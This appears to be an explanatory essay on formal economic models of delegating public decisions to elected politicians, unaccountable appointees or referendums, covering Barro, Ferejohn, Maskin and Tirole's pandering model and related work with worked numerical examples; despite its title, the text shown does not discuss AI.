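# Formal models of when to delegate policy to unaccountable officials, and what they predict for AI risk

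## Elected politicians, appointed officials and the question the models ask

Formal models of delegation, most of them by economists, describe mathematically what happens when a society gives a public decision to one kind of official rather than another. The aim is to find out which decisions are best made by elected politicians, which by appointed officials, and which by voters in a referendum.

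British monetary and tax policy illustrate the choice. Parliament sets tax rates, and voters can remove its members at the next election. The Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, as the Bank of England's *Bank rate increased to 4%* (2026) states, and its members are not elected. On 5 November 2026 the committee voted eight to one to raise its benchmark rate to 4 per cent, and the dissenter wanted a bigger rise, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). Politicians still choose the inflation target that the Bank tries to hit.

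The standard economic argument for independent central banks is that governments promise low inflation and are then tempted to break the promise. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) points out that governments break promises about taxes too. Yet societies almost never give tax policy to an independent body. The economist Alan Blinder argued in 1997 that an agency modelled on a central bank could run some parts of fiscal policy, and the Business Council of Australia made a similar proposal in 1999. A theory of delegation should help us judge whether they were right.

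### Hiring someone who knows more than you do

Economists treat voters as a principal, who wants something done, and officials as agents, who do it on the principal's behalf. Voters have good reason to delegate, because officials specialise in public decisions and a single citizen has little incentive to study a question that one vote will almost certainly not settle. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter's complaint that the average citizen works harder at a game of bridge than at a political problem.

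People hire agents for their better information, which also makes the agents hard to control. Suppose a minister lets a contractor overcharge the state for a bridge and expects a well-paid job from the same contractor later. Voters see the bridge and the tax bill but not the deal. This is moral hazard, in which the agent's behaviour is hidden and would improve if someone were watching. Now suppose another minister takes no favours but sincerely wants a policy that voters would reject if they understood it. More watching does not help much here, because the minister already had that goal on taking office. This is adverse selection, in which the agent's type, meaning their goals or ability, is hidden from the people hiring them.

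Elections can remedy each problem. The prospect of losing office may discipline officials who would otherwise pursue their own goals, and voting lets the public keep officials who seem to share its goals and remove the rest. Maskin and Tirole call these the "moral-hazard-correcting" and "adverse-selection-correcting" effects of accountability. In this literature, an accountable official, or politician, is one who stays in office only if voters re-elect them.

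### How the threat of dismissal works

The formal study of discipline goes back to two papers. *The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973) models identical taxpayers who agree on how much the government should spend. Their officeholder wants to spend more because some of the money comes back as "political income", such as lecture fees, campaign contributions and promises of future work from grateful contractors. Without the threat of an election, the officeholder overspends.

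Barro then worked out how far an election pulls spending back. An officeholder who could serve one more term has two options. She can take the largest possible political income now and lose her seat, or she can hold back now, win, and take the maximum during her last term, when there is no further election to worry about. She holds back only if voters leave her enough in the meantime. The least they can leave her is

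M(1 − d) + (w − W)d

where M is the largest political income she could take, W her salary, w what she would earn outside politics, and d the value today of a pound that arrives one term later. Take M as £100,000 a year, her salary as £50,000 and her outside pay as £80,000. With four-year terms and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, d is about 0.82, and the formula gives about £43,000. The election has cut the abuse by more than half, and voters cannot push it any lower without making her prefer to grab everything and go. Two-year terms would bring the figure down to about £37,000. So, interestingly, would a pay rise, since a better-paid official has more to lose: with a salary of £60,000 the voters need tolerate only about £34,000. Barro's conclusion was that electoral control works, but only in part.

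Electoral control is weakest in an official's last term. Barro suggested that pensions or party appointments might keep retiring officials honest. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, thought the problem extended to earlier terms. If everyone knows when an official will retire, voters have no reason to re-elect her for a last term in which she will ignore them. Because she can foresee this, she has no reason to behave well in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn therefore assumed no fixed end date, on the view that political parties outlast their members.

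He also made the official's conduct properly invisible. In his model voters see only how well they have fared, which is the official's effort multiplied by luck. The official knows how lucky the times are before choosing how hard to work. Voters set a standard and re-elect anyone who meets it. Say that luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that effort costs the official one unit per unit, and that keeping office is worth 0.8 to her. If voters set the standard at 0.4, she needs effort of 0.4 divided by luck, which is worth her while whenever luck is at least one half. She then meets the standard half the time, and voters get 0.2 on average. A tougher standard of 0.6 sounds better for them, but she now gives up unless luck reaches 0.75, and their average falls to 0.15. An easy standard of 0.2 also yields 0.15, because she meets it often and does little. (The example holds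 the value of office fixed; in the full model that value depends on the standard too.)

### What "equilibrium" means here

Ferejohn's voters cannot control officials just by announcing a harsh standard, because officials will consider whether voters would carry out the threat. The predictions throughout this literature are equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each participant, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan, and in which beliefs about other people fit what those people actually do. When Barro predicts partial control, he means that officials and voters are each doing the best they can given how the other group behaves.

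In the Barro and Ferejohn models, voters' threat to fire an incumbent is credible because all candidates are alike. Voters neither gain nor lose by replacing the incumbent, and the theory depends on them choosing to punish bad results anyway. Maskin and Tirole noticed that once candidates differ even slightly, voters will want to keep the better one, whatever standard they announced beforehand.

Candidates do differ, and the political scientist James Fearon did much to bring that fact into the theory. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012), a chapter first printed in 1999, contrasts selecting good types with sanctioning poor performance. The two can conflict. Suppose six candidates in ten share the voters' goals, an official makes one decision in each of two terms, and voters see after the first term whether the decision was right. If fear of defeat makes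 every official choose well in the first term, voters get one right decision for certain but learn nothing about whom they elected. The chance of a right decision in the second term, when that fear is gone, is then 0.6, for an expected total of 1.6. If officials instead follow their own goals from the start, the chance of a right decision in the first term is only 0.6, but voters can identify the bad types by their wrong decisions and replace them with new draws from the same pool. The chance in the second term then rises to 0.84, for a total of 1.44. Discipline gives the higher total here, but selection would if the second decision mattered more than about 1.7 times as much as the first.

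Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, proved that this kind of trade-off can leave voters worse off overall. Stronger incentives may make it harder to learn about politicians, and that loss may outweigh the gain from extra effort. Most such models cover only two terms, but Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, model an endless sequence of elections in which some politicians always work hard and others work only to keep their jobs. Where effort is not very burdensome, results are easy to interpret and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which everyone works hard all the time. There are also equilibria in which shirking keeps recurring, because voters sometimes dismiss incumbents with good reputations, which gives incumbents less reason to protect them. A country's political norms determine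 which of these equilibria it ends up in. Where conditions for discipline are poor, every equilibrium ends with voters finding a politician who always works hard and keeping that person for good. This result is a reason not to assume that stronger electoral incentives are always better in the long run.

### Choosing the institution in advance

So far the voters have been choosing people. Barro, following James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, distinguished such everyday choices from constitutional ones, which set the rules for the everyday ones. Maskin and Tirole, who define a constitution as "a specification of who gets to decide what", treat the choice between elected and appointed officials as constitutional. Alesina and Tabellini do the same. In their model, society assigns a task to a politician or a bureaucrat at a "constitutional table", before the official chooses how hard to work and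 before anyone knows how able the official is. Voters at the table do not know whether a policy will later favour them, so they choose behind a veil of ignorance.

To compare institutions, the modeller finds how officials behave in equilibrium under each one, works out how well voters do in every possible case, and averages over the cases according to their probability. The institution with the highest average, called expected voter welfare, ranks first. As a simple example, suppose that the option voters favour in advance is right 60 per cent of the time, and that an appointed official who always knows the right answer has a 70 per cent chance of wanting it. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a referendum scores 0.6 per decision and the appointed official 0.7. The ranking reflects the sort of people likely to fill each institution, so any particular appointee may still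 turn out badly.

Alesina and Tabellini assume that people can see how well officials perform but cannot write enforceable contracts that pay them for it, since public policy has many goals that are hard to measure. This assumption is reasonable. They concede that if society could write such contracts, an appointed official on the right contract would always do better than a politician, and their question would be pointless. Without them, society is left with cruder incentives, such as re-election or professional esteem, which the models compare.

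### Three pictures of the unelected official

An appointed official's decisions depend on what the official wants, and the models make different assumptions about that. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the appointed official, called a "judge", stays in office whatever she decides. She cares about her legacy, so she picks the option she believes in, and how well the public does depends on whether her goals match its own. American federal judges, who have life tenure, are the obvious example, but Maskin and Tirole also include any bureaucrat whose actions don't appreciably affect their tenure.

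Alesina and Tabellini's "bureaucrat" has no such convictions and works hard so that professional peers and future employers will think he is able. Their best example is Alan Greenspan. They remark that he surely still cared how people rated his handling of monetary policy after he had retired from the Federal Reserve.

Society picks the third kind of official because the official disagrees with it. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argued that a country can gain from a central banker who minds inflation more than its citizens do, because people expect lower prices under such a banker. Rogoff's later note, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, added that Congress might well complain about the banker's interest rates and still reappoint him.

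Only Maskin and Tirole's judge is strictly unaccountable. Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat answers to his profession, and Rogoff's banker comes up for reappointment. Maskin and Tirole note that most appointed officials have supervisors, but they leave supervisors out to avoid modeling what the supervisors want. These differences matter when applying the results. Any of the three models could describe the Bank of England's committee, but each would make a different case for its independence. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the case would rest on the members' goals; in Alesina and Tabellini's, on how well outsiders can judge their skill; and in Rogoff's, on how wisely they were chosen.

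All these models judge a way of making decisions only by its results. Maskin and Tirole give voters one point for each right decision and nothing for taking part, and Alesina and Tabellini's citizens care only about the policy outcome. Many people think voting is also valuable in itself, because it treats citizens as equals or gives them a reason to accept decisions they dislike. They can accept the models' arithmetic, but they would have to add the value of voting to it. In the example above, where the appointed official scored 0.7 and the referendum 0.6, anyone who values deciding together at more than 0.1 points should still prefer the referendum.

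## How re-election can push an informed politician to the popular but wrong choice

The example at the end of the last section involved a single decision. Maskin and Tirole's model has two, with an election in between. The prospect of that election can lead a politician to make the wrong first decision, even when the politician knows which choice is right and would like to make it.

### Two decisions and one election

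A government might have to decide whether to ban a pesticide after a health scare. Voters think a ban is 60 per cent likely to be the right choice, but it would be wrong if farmers replaced the chemical with something worse. Maskin and Tirole call the option that voters favour in advance *a*, the popular action, and the other option *b*. The probability that *a* is right is p, which is 0.6 here and measures how much voters know. It cannot fall below one half, because *b* would then be the popular action. It is closer to one half for specialised subjects and higher for questions that voters have long been familiar with, including those that depend mainly on basic values.

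Here p measures how confident voters are that the ban is right, not how many of them want it. If they all want it but without much confidence, p is close to one half. Maskin and Tirole also use p for the true chance that the popular action is right, so their voters may know little but correctly judge how little they know. They take p as given, whereas *The Division of Understanding* (2026) makes voters' knowledge of policy depend on how the economy organises their work.

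The minister, unlike the voters, knows which action is right. With probability s she is congruent, meaning that she wants what voters would want if they knew what she knows. Otherwise she wants the opposite. (A milder disagreement would leave the results much the same, according to Maskin and Tirole.) She gets a benefit G whenever she makes the decision she prefers, and a benefit R from each term in office, for the salary, the prestige and the pleasure of being in charge. She gets G only if she makes the decision herself, since she wants people to remember her for it. Her office motive is

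delta = β(G + R)/G

where β is the value today of a benefit that arrives one term later. This is the value of staying in office divided by the value of making her preferred decision now. If G is 100, R is 50 and β is 0.9, delta is 1.35, and anything above 1 counts as strong. With the same G and β, an R of just over 11 would already be enough. So a strong office motive does not require much vanity or greed. Most of what such a minister gains by staying may be the chance to make the next decision well.

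Voters again score one point for each right decision. Before the second decision, they learn nothing about whether the first was right, which is plausible for a pesticide whose effects take years to appear. The next section drops this assumption, which changes the answers a good deal.

### Four expected scores

In the second period, with no further election ahead, ministers and appointees both follow their own preferences and make the right decision with probability s.

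If voters decide both questions themselves, they choose the popular action each time and expect 2p points. An unaccountable official follows her own preference each time, so voters expect 2s points.

Suppose a minister with a strong office motive prefers *b*, and voters re-elect ministers who choose *a* and dismiss those who choose *b*. Choosing *b* gives her G now and nothing later, while choosing *a* gives her nothing now and delta times G later, which is more. She therefore bans the pesticide, whether she prefers *b* because it is right or because the manufacturer is a friend. A minister who prefers *a* also chooses it. Every minister therefore chooses the popular action, which is right with probability p. The second decision is right with probability s, so voters expect p + s.

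That is halfway between 2p and 2s. A politician with a strong office motive therefore does worse than the better of the other two arrangements, unless p and s are equal, in which case all three do equally well. In effect, the public decides the first question by referendum, and an official it cannot remove decides the second.

If every minister chooses the popular action, voters learn nothing about a minister from her choice and have no particular reason to reward it. They could just as well reward the unpopular action, and then every minister would choose that. Maskin and Tirole rule this out by adding a few officials who always follow their convictions. Among these officials, those who choose *a* are more likely to be congruent, because *a* is more likely to be right. This small difference is enough to make voters favour whoever chose *a*. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article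 (2011) on related research by the political scientist Kenneth Shotts used the phrase "asymmetric burden of proof" for the advantage that popular actions have when voters are unlikely to learn the results.

In the last case, the politician has a weak office motive. She would rather make the decision she prefers than keep her job, so voters can learn something from her choice. Suppose *a* is right with probability p = 0.6 and a minister is congruent with probability s = 0.8. A congruent minister chooses *a* when it is right, and a non-congruent one chooses it when it is wrong, so the probability of seeing *a* is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. About 86 per cent (0.48/0.56) of ministers who choose *a* are congruent, compared with about 73 per cent of those who choose *b*. A newcomer is congruent with probability 80 per cent, so voters re-elect ministers who choose *a* and replace those who choose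 *b*.

The first decision is right with probability 0.8. The second is right if voters kept a congruent minister (0.48) or if they replaced the minister and drew a congruent newcomer (0.44 × 0.8, or 0.352). The total is 1.632, and the general formula is

s[1 + s + 2p(1 − s)]

Subtracting 2s leaves s(1 − s)(2p − 1), which is positive as long as voters know anything and some officials are not congruent. A politician with a weak office motive therefore always scores higher than the unaccountable official. Both make the same first decision, but voters can replace only the politician. The table gives the four scores for this case and three others.

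| p | s | Referendum | Unaccountable official | Politician, strong office motive | Politician, weak office motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.200 | 1.600 | 1.400 | 1.632 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.100 | 1.040 | 1.070 | 1.065 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 1.240 | 1.200 | 1.220 | 1.258 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.800 | 1.600 | 1.700 | 1.728 |

### Why poor voter knowledge is not enough

In the second row of the table, voters know almost nothing, yet they should still hold a referendum, because officials are so likely to want something else that the officials' knowledge is of no use. People often cite this model to argue that experts should decide what the public does not understand, but this case is a counterexample. Delegation to an unaccountable official requires s to be greater than p, and a technical question lowers p without raising s.

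It also requires a strong office motive. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.8, the unaccountable official comes first only if the politician would pander. Otherwise she comes a close second. Voters learn little about a politician from which side she took on a question they barely understand, so the advantage of being able to remove her, s(1 − s)(2p − 1), shrinks to zero as p approaches one half. Here it is 0.032 points, while a pandering politician leaves voters 0.2 points worse off than the unaccountable official would. Someone writing a constitution without knowing which kind of politician the country would get should prefer the politician only if the chance of a strong office motive is below about 14 per cent. That calculation goes a step beyond the paper, but it shows why low p matters even though it is not sufficient. When p is low, voters gain little from elections if the politician doesn't pander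 and lose much more if she does.

The third requirement is slow feedback, which the model has assumed so far.

### Whether better election rules could help

Maskin and Tirole also looked for arrangements that would do better than all four. If a constitution could fix the probability of re-election after each action, a minister with a delta of 1.25 would stop pandering if the popular action gave her only an 80 per cent chance of re-election, because her gain from it would no longer exceed G. Voters would then learn something from her choice and could still dismiss every minister who chose *b*. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.8, the voters' score would be about 1.626, slightly better than the 1.6 they would get from the unaccountable official.

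Under this rule, someone would have to dismiss one popular minister in five by lottery. But once the popular choice has become informative, voters expect a minister who made it to do better than a newcomer, and they will want to keep her for certain. In his lecture slides *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, Maskin (2010) judged the rule most likely unenforceable.

A second arrangement helps when the office motive is weak and p is a little above s. The minister makes the first decision and stands for re-election, and if she loses, voters make the second decision themselves instead of electing somebody new. In the third row of the table, this raises the politician's score from 1.258 to 1.267. Maskin thought the advantage might exist only because the model has a last period.

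Campaign promises could also help, or they could do harm. If promises don't bind, every candidate will say whatever wins, and voters learn nothing. If they bind, the result depends on how badly candidates want the job. Candidates who would carry out a policy they dislike in order to win will all promise the popular action, so they pander in the second period as well, and the score falls to that of a referendum. If candidates promise only what they believe in, about four in five will promise the right action when s is 0.8, so in a large field voters can elect someone from the majority.

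### When it takes work to find the right answer

So far the official has known the answer for nothing. Maskin and Tirole next suppose that she must spend a cost c to find out, and that otherwise she knows no more than the voters. Let G be 100, c be 20 and p be 0.6. An unaccountable official who is congruent can go along with the public's guess and get 60 on average, or she can investigate and get 100 minus 20. She investigates, and in general she will do so if

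(1 − p)G ≥ c

A congruent politician who is facing an election has more to consider. Investigating is useful to her only when it shows that *b* is right, and acting on that finding will lose her the job. Her expected gain of (1 − p)G must therefore cover both the cost c and the expected loss of office, which is (1 − p) × delta × G. Rearranged, the condition is

delta + c/[(1 − p)G] ≤ 1

Here the second term is 0.5, so delta must be 0.5 or less. A weak office motive is no longer enough to prevent pandering.

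With a delta of 0.6, the congruent politician does not investigate and chooses the popular action. The non-congruent politician does investigate. Her test has p in place of 1 − p and is easier to pass, because she usually dislikes the popular action and so has more to gain from checking. The only ministers who study the pesticide are therefore those who will use what they learn against the public, and the first decision is right with probability 0.48. The election works better than before, since nearly every minister who defies the public is now non-congruent, and the second decision is right with probability 0.896. But the expected number of right decisions is 1.376, against 1.6 for the unaccountable official. When information took no effort to get, the politician with a weak office motive always did better than the official.

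This is the paper's best argument for giving technical decisions to people who do not face election. Maskin and Tirole add that a politician with a strong office motive will pay for opinion polls instead, which is pure waste in their model. They admit this may be an exaggeration, because they assume public opinion carries no information about the right answer beyond what everyone already knows.

The argument only works if the unaccountable official cares about the decision. If G is zero, she never investigates, however secure her job. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, studied this problem in the American civil service. Their officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards, and the legislature cannot tell which is which. Much of what an official learns, such as an agency's records and procedures, is worth little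 in other jobs, so people hesitate to learn it if they may soon have to leave or if someone else will decide how to use it.

Secure tenure removes the first worry, but it gives officials no reason to study. To give them one, the legislature has to offer discretion, meaning freedom to bend policy towards their own tastes, which only zealots value. Gailmard and Patty found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody acquires expertise or stays long. In the other, zealots become experts and make a career of it. No equilibrium has officials who are both expert and neutral, the ideal of the civil service reformers. Expertise may then reduce congruence, and a government cannot freely choose s and the official's knowledge separately.

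### Which decisions are too important to leave to appointees

Maskin and Tirole conclude that the most important decisions should go to politicians, which seems at odds with their case for judges. When the legacy from one decision, such as whether to go to war, is much larger than usual, the value of holding office next term is unchanged, because the next decision will probably be an ordinary one. Delta for this decision therefore falls. In the earlier example, raising G from 100 to 200 for the first decision alone reduces delta from 1.35 to 0.675, so the minister now prefers doing what she believes in to being re-elected. She is also more willing to investigate, because the same G appears in the condition for costly information. With c at 20, her total is 0.675 + 0.25 = 0.925, which is under 1.

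The politician would not necessarily decide about the war better than an unaccountable official. Each follows her own convictions, so each is right with probability s. The politician's advantage is that voters can remove her afterwards based on what she did, which is worth the same 0.032 points as before. That is a weak reason for a constitutional rule, and it disappears if the war has effects that voters can't connect with any one person, because the official must expect people to remember the decision as hers.

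A decision can be important to the public without giving the minister who makes it a large personal stake. Maskin and Tirole think large public and private stakes are likely to go together, and for a war they probably do. But when a decision's benefit is to prevent harm decades later, the minister's share of the credit could be close to zero. Delta would then be high, and the model would point towards the unaccountable official instead.

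The case for a referendum also gets stronger as the first decision becomes more important, because screening out bad ministers improves only later decisions. In the third row of the table, the politician does slightly better than the referendum when both decisions matter equally. The referendum does better if the first decision matters more than about 1.9 times as much as the second.

### How much an unaccountable official should be free to decide

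The US Supreme Court can rule only on the cases that come before it and must decide them under existing law. Congress can pass any law it likes, subject to the Court. To explain this difference, Maskin and Tirole add a third option, the status quo, whose value to the public everyone knows. Society must decide whether to let an official choose between *a* and *b* or require her to keep the status quo.

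Society should let an unaccountable official choose only if s, her expected score per decision, exceeds the value of the status quo. For a politician who does not pander, the threshold is half of her total score, which is higher. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.8, the threshold is 0.8 for the appointee and 0.816 for the politician. If the status quo is worth 0.81 per decision, society should let the politician depart from it but not the appointee. Letting a politician act also shows voters what she is like, which is useless information about an official nobody can remove.

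The difference is small, and it holds only for politicians with a weak office motive. A pandering politician has a threshold of 0.7, so by the paper's formulas she should have less discretion than the unaccountable official. Maskin and Tirole set this case aside because a pandering politician is never the best choice. Real constitutions cannot always exclude such politicians, and they give wide powers to legislators who strongly want re-election.

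Voters' dislike of risk is another reason to limit appointees. An official who serves for two periods is right both times or wrong both times, while two separately chosen officials are less likely to be wrong twice. Maskin uses this point in his slides to argue for a narrow scope for unaccountable officials, and in the paper it also supports shorter terms, up to the point where the cost of training replacements outweighs the benefit. *Pandering and pork-barrel politics* (Maskin and Tirole, 2019) offers a different explanation for elected officials' larger budgets, which is that politicians are harder to restrain. They want to spend money on the groups whose votes they need. A tight cap makes them hide that spending off the books and cut useful programmes to make room for it, so a loose cap does less damage.

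Gailmard and Patty's result counts against all this. If discretion is what persuades appointees to become experts, a government that limits that discretion may find that they know no more than the voters do, which removes the reason for appointing them. But in Maskin and Tirole's discretion argument, expertise takes no effort to acquire, and Gailmard and Patty's legislature cannot adjust an official's later discretion in light of how her first policy turned out. A sensible rule would have to weigh the gain in knowledge against the risk of giving power to the wrong person, and neither paper fully models that tradeoff.

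### Officials who can be wrong

The assumption that officials know the right answer carries much of the case for delegation. Suppose instead that an official judges correctly only with probability r. A congruent official decides well when her judgement is correct. A non-congruent official decides well only by mistake, when she misjudges which action is right and so picks it while trying to avoid it. The chance of a right decision becomes

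sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)

If an official shares the public's goals with probability s = 0.8 and judges correctly with probability r = 0.7, the official makes the right choice for the public with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. That is barely better than the 0.6 that voters would achieve alone, while a perfectly informed official would achieve 0.8. The official's advantage over voters disappears when r falls to two thirds.

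The other differences shrink in the same way. Over two decisions the unaccountable official now scores 1.24, the pandering politician 1.22 and the referendum 1.2. Elections also become worse at identifying good ministers, since a congruent minister will often pick the unpopular action by mistake. The advantage of a politician with a weak office motive over the unaccountable official falls from 0.032 to about 0.005. If nobody knows the answer, the scores hardly differ, and it is reasonable to choose who decides based on the value of voting itself.

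The formula treats r as fixed, but the earlier results on costly information suggest that it depends on the institution. One would expect officials who face no election to have a higher r, and Iaryczower, Lewis and Shum (2013), in *To elect or to appoint?*, estimate that this is true of justices on American state supreme courts. But an expert's r may be no higher than a layman's when a question is new to everybody, so a low p is not evidence of a high r.

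### Where the share of congruent officials comes from

Maskin and Tirole assume that politicians and unaccountable officials are drawn from the same pool, so both have the same s. This isolates the effect of the election, but no country picks its central bankers at random. The paper lists other ways of nominating judges among the subjects for further research.

The comparison changes if the share of congruent officials, s, differs from the share of congruent politicians. Suppose p is 0.6 and 80 per cent of politicians are congruent. A pandering politician scores 1.4, so an unaccountable official is better if s is above 0.7. Against a politician with a weak office motive, s must be above 0.816. Delegation can therefore be better even with a slightly worse pool of appointees if politicians pander, but it needs a slightly better pool if they don't.

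Some factors lower the appointees' share. Gailmard and Patty point out that people who apply to an environmental or workplace safety agency tend to care more about its subject than the average citizen does, and that such officials often hold different views from the politicians they work for. Appointments, like other decisions, can also be popular or unpopular, so a president with a strong office motive may nominate the candidate voters like best. The nominee's s then depends on how well voters judge candidates.

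Other forces raise the share of appointees who are congruent. Suppose a president and a senate each know a nominee's goals and accept only someone who shares their own, and each is congruent with probability 0.8, independently of the other. They will agree on a congruent nominee 64 per cent of the time and on a non-congruent one 4 per cent of the time, so about 94 per cent of appointees will be congruent. The post will stay vacant in the remaining 32 per cent of cases. If the same faction controls both bodies, the second check adds nothing and the share falls back to 80 per cent.

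*Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures* (Vlaicu 2009) develops a fuller version, in which an elected legislature appoints the executive and can dismiss it. The executive proposes a policy, and the legislature, which learns about results sooner than the public, approves or blocks it. A legislature that shares the voters' goals and understands the issue can demand the right policy where voters would have demanded the popular one. On complex issues, where voters have no firm view, the appointed executive always has better incentives than an elected one. On simple issues, it has better incentives only when it badly wants to keep the job.

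The insulation fails if voters believe the two branches have the same motives. They will then blame the legislature for what its appointee does, and the appointee will pander to protect the legislature. Vlaicu compared only how executives behave, not how well voters do overall. The later *Hierarchical accountability in government* (Vlaicu and Whalley, 2016) found that when voters' expertise is low or policymakers are likely to be congruent, they use an informed intermediary to shield the policymaker. Much the same conditions favour the unaccountable official over the referendum in Maskin and Tirole's model.

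Most appointed officials also share their decisions with politicians. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician and a bureaucrat who each propose a policy. If they disagree, the bureaucrat prevails with a fixed probability. Either one may be good or bad, and voters see only the resulting policy. Pandering here means that, to look clean and win another term, a good politician avoids policies that voters associate with capture by special interests, such as lower corporate taxes, even when those policies are right.

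If the popular mistake would do little harm, a good bureaucrat may go along with it to help a good politician win. But if bureaucrats have enough power over policy, good politicians stop pandering. Too much power is dangerous, because the bureaucrat may be the captured one. Lodato and his colleagues found that an intermediate level of bureaucratic power can be best for voters, and that more bureaucratic influence can improve accountability even when bureaucrats are more likely than politicians to be corrupt.

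## What changes when voters learn the results before they vote

Voters sometimes learn before an election whether the last decision was right. If the government bans the pesticide in spring and the harvest collapses by autumn, people will know the ban was a mistake long before an election two years later. Maskin and Tirole write q for the probability that voters learn this before they vote. The previous section assumed that q was zero.

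Raising q doesn't change the score of the referendum, because each question is separate from the next, or of the unaccountable official, because nobody can remove her. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.8, the referendum still scores 1.2 and the official 1.6. A politician with a weak office motive also behaves as before, but her score rises from 1.632 towards 1.76 as q approaches 1, because voters who see the results learn her type exactly. A politician with a strong office motive changes most. She scores 1.4 when voters learn nothing, and can score anything from 1.4 to 1.8 when they might learn the results.

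### Three ways a minister can respond

Let delta be 2, and suppose that a congruent minister knows that the popular ban would be wrong. Voters keep a minister who chose the ban unless they learn that it was a mistake, and they dismiss one who refused it unless they learn that she was right. If she bans the pesticide, she keeps her job with probability 1 − q, which is worth delta(1 − q). If she refuses, she gets the decision she believes in, worth 1, and keeps her job with probability q, for a total of 1 + delta × q. She therefore panders when

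delta(1 − 2q) ≥ 1

With delta at 2, this holds up to q = 0.25. At q = 0.1, pandering is worth 1.8 to the minister and honesty 1.2. At q = 0.4, pandering is worth 1.2 and honesty 1.8. As long as every minister panders, voters still get p + s, or 1.4. They may learn that the ban was wrong, but every minister would have chosen it, so they learn nothing about this one.

Fast feedback can make even a minister with bad goals do the right thing. The manufacturer's friend wants whichever decision is wrong for the public. Suppose that voters who have heard nothing treat both choices alike. Making the wrong decision is worth 1 to him, but he loses his job if the results come out in time, an expected loss of delta × q. If delta × q is at least 1, which requires q to be at least 0.5 when delta is 2, he makes the right decision, and so does every other minister. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking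 pandering", because the minister is trying to please future voters, who may know how things turned out. The first decision is certain to be right and the second is right with probability s, so the score is 1 + s, or 1.8.

When delta × q is below 1, partial pandering is also possible. Congruent ministers follow their convictions, as do non-congruent ministers who want the popular action. The remaining non-congruent ministers, who dislike the popular action when it is right, sometimes choose it anyway, which is good for the public. With p at 0.6, they do so one time in three. At that rate, 80 per cent of the ministers choosing each action are congruent, the same share as among newcomers, so voters who haven't learned the results are indifferent between keeping the minister and replacing her. They can then re-elect at random, making re-election just likely enough after the popular action that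 non-congruent ministers who dislike it are indifferent between the two actions.

The first decision is now right with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.8, for an expected total of 1.64 right decisions. This leaves out the 0.128q that voters gain when feedback arrives and they dismiss a minister who was wrong.

| Chance that voters learn in time (q) | What a politician with delta = 2 may do | Politician's score | Unaccountable official's score |
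|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full pandering | 1.400 | 1.600 |
| 0.1 | Full or partial pandering | 1.400 or 1.653 | 1.600 |
| 0.2 | Full or partial pandering | 1.400 or 1.666 | 1.600 |
| 0.4 | Partial pandering | 1.691 | 1.600 |
| 0.5 or more | Forward-looking pandering | 1.800 | 1.600 |

### Which outcome a country would get

When q is low, full and partial pandering are both equilibria, and the model gives no reason to expect one over the other. When q is barely above zero, someone writing a constitution should prefer the unaccountable official if she thinks the chance of full pandering is more than about one in six. At q = 0.2, the threshold is about one in four.

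The ambiguity gets worse when politicians want the job very badly. If delta is 4, full pandering is possible up to q = 0.375, and forward-looking pandering is possible from q = 0.25. Between those values, the same ministers facing the same facts could give voters a payoff of 1.4 or 1.8, depending on what everyone expects voters to reward. This overlap exists whenever delta is above 3.

The 1.8 also depends on how the model ends. A newcomer elected after the first decision serves a single term and never faces voters again, so she behaves no better than an incumbent. Maskin and Tirole note that if officials overlapped, with each newcomer facing re-election, ministers would no longer always make the right choice, however fast the feedback. Voters would then have reason to prefer newcomers, who still have something to lose, and would keep only an incumbent whom results had proved right. This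 outcome looks much like partial pandering and seems closer to real elections, so 1.8 is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

Even so, fast feedback weakens the case for appointees considerably. An appointee would now beat a politician only if the share of congruent appointees were above 0.9, compared with 0.7 under full pandering.

Feedback also undercuts the argument that politicians won't pay to investigate technical questions. If voters treat both choices alike when they hear nothing, and keep only ministers who were right when they do hear, then a congruent politician investigates when

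(1 − p)(1 + delta × q)G ≥ c

The paper does not work out this case, but the politician's condition for learning the answer is easier to meet than the unaccountable official's, which lacks the factor (1 + delta × q). With p at 0.6, G at 100 and delta × q equal to 1, the politician would give up as much as 80 to learn the answer, and the appointee only 40. So slow feedback, more than technicality, makes elected officials reluctant to study a question.

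### When politicians want to look able

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters try to learn what the minister wants. In the earlier *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, they try to learn how good an executive's judgement is. Able executives have better information than less able ones about which policy will work. All of them want to choose well and to be re-elected. Voters may or may not see the policy's results before the election.

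The executive's choice depends on how strong the challenger looks. Suppose, for example, that the popular policy is right 60 per cent of the time and a less able executive gets advice that is correct 70 per cent of the time. If the advice favours the unpopular policy, that policy is about 61 per cent likely to be right. Suppose also that voters have an even chance of learning the result before they vote.

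If the challenger is weak, voters keep the president unless they see her proved wrong. She does best to follow the advice and choose the unpopular policy, which is less likely to fail. If the challenger is strong, voters keep the president only if they see her proved right. She still does best to follow the advice, because the unpopular policy gives her a 30 per cent chance of winning, compared with 20 per cent for the popular one.

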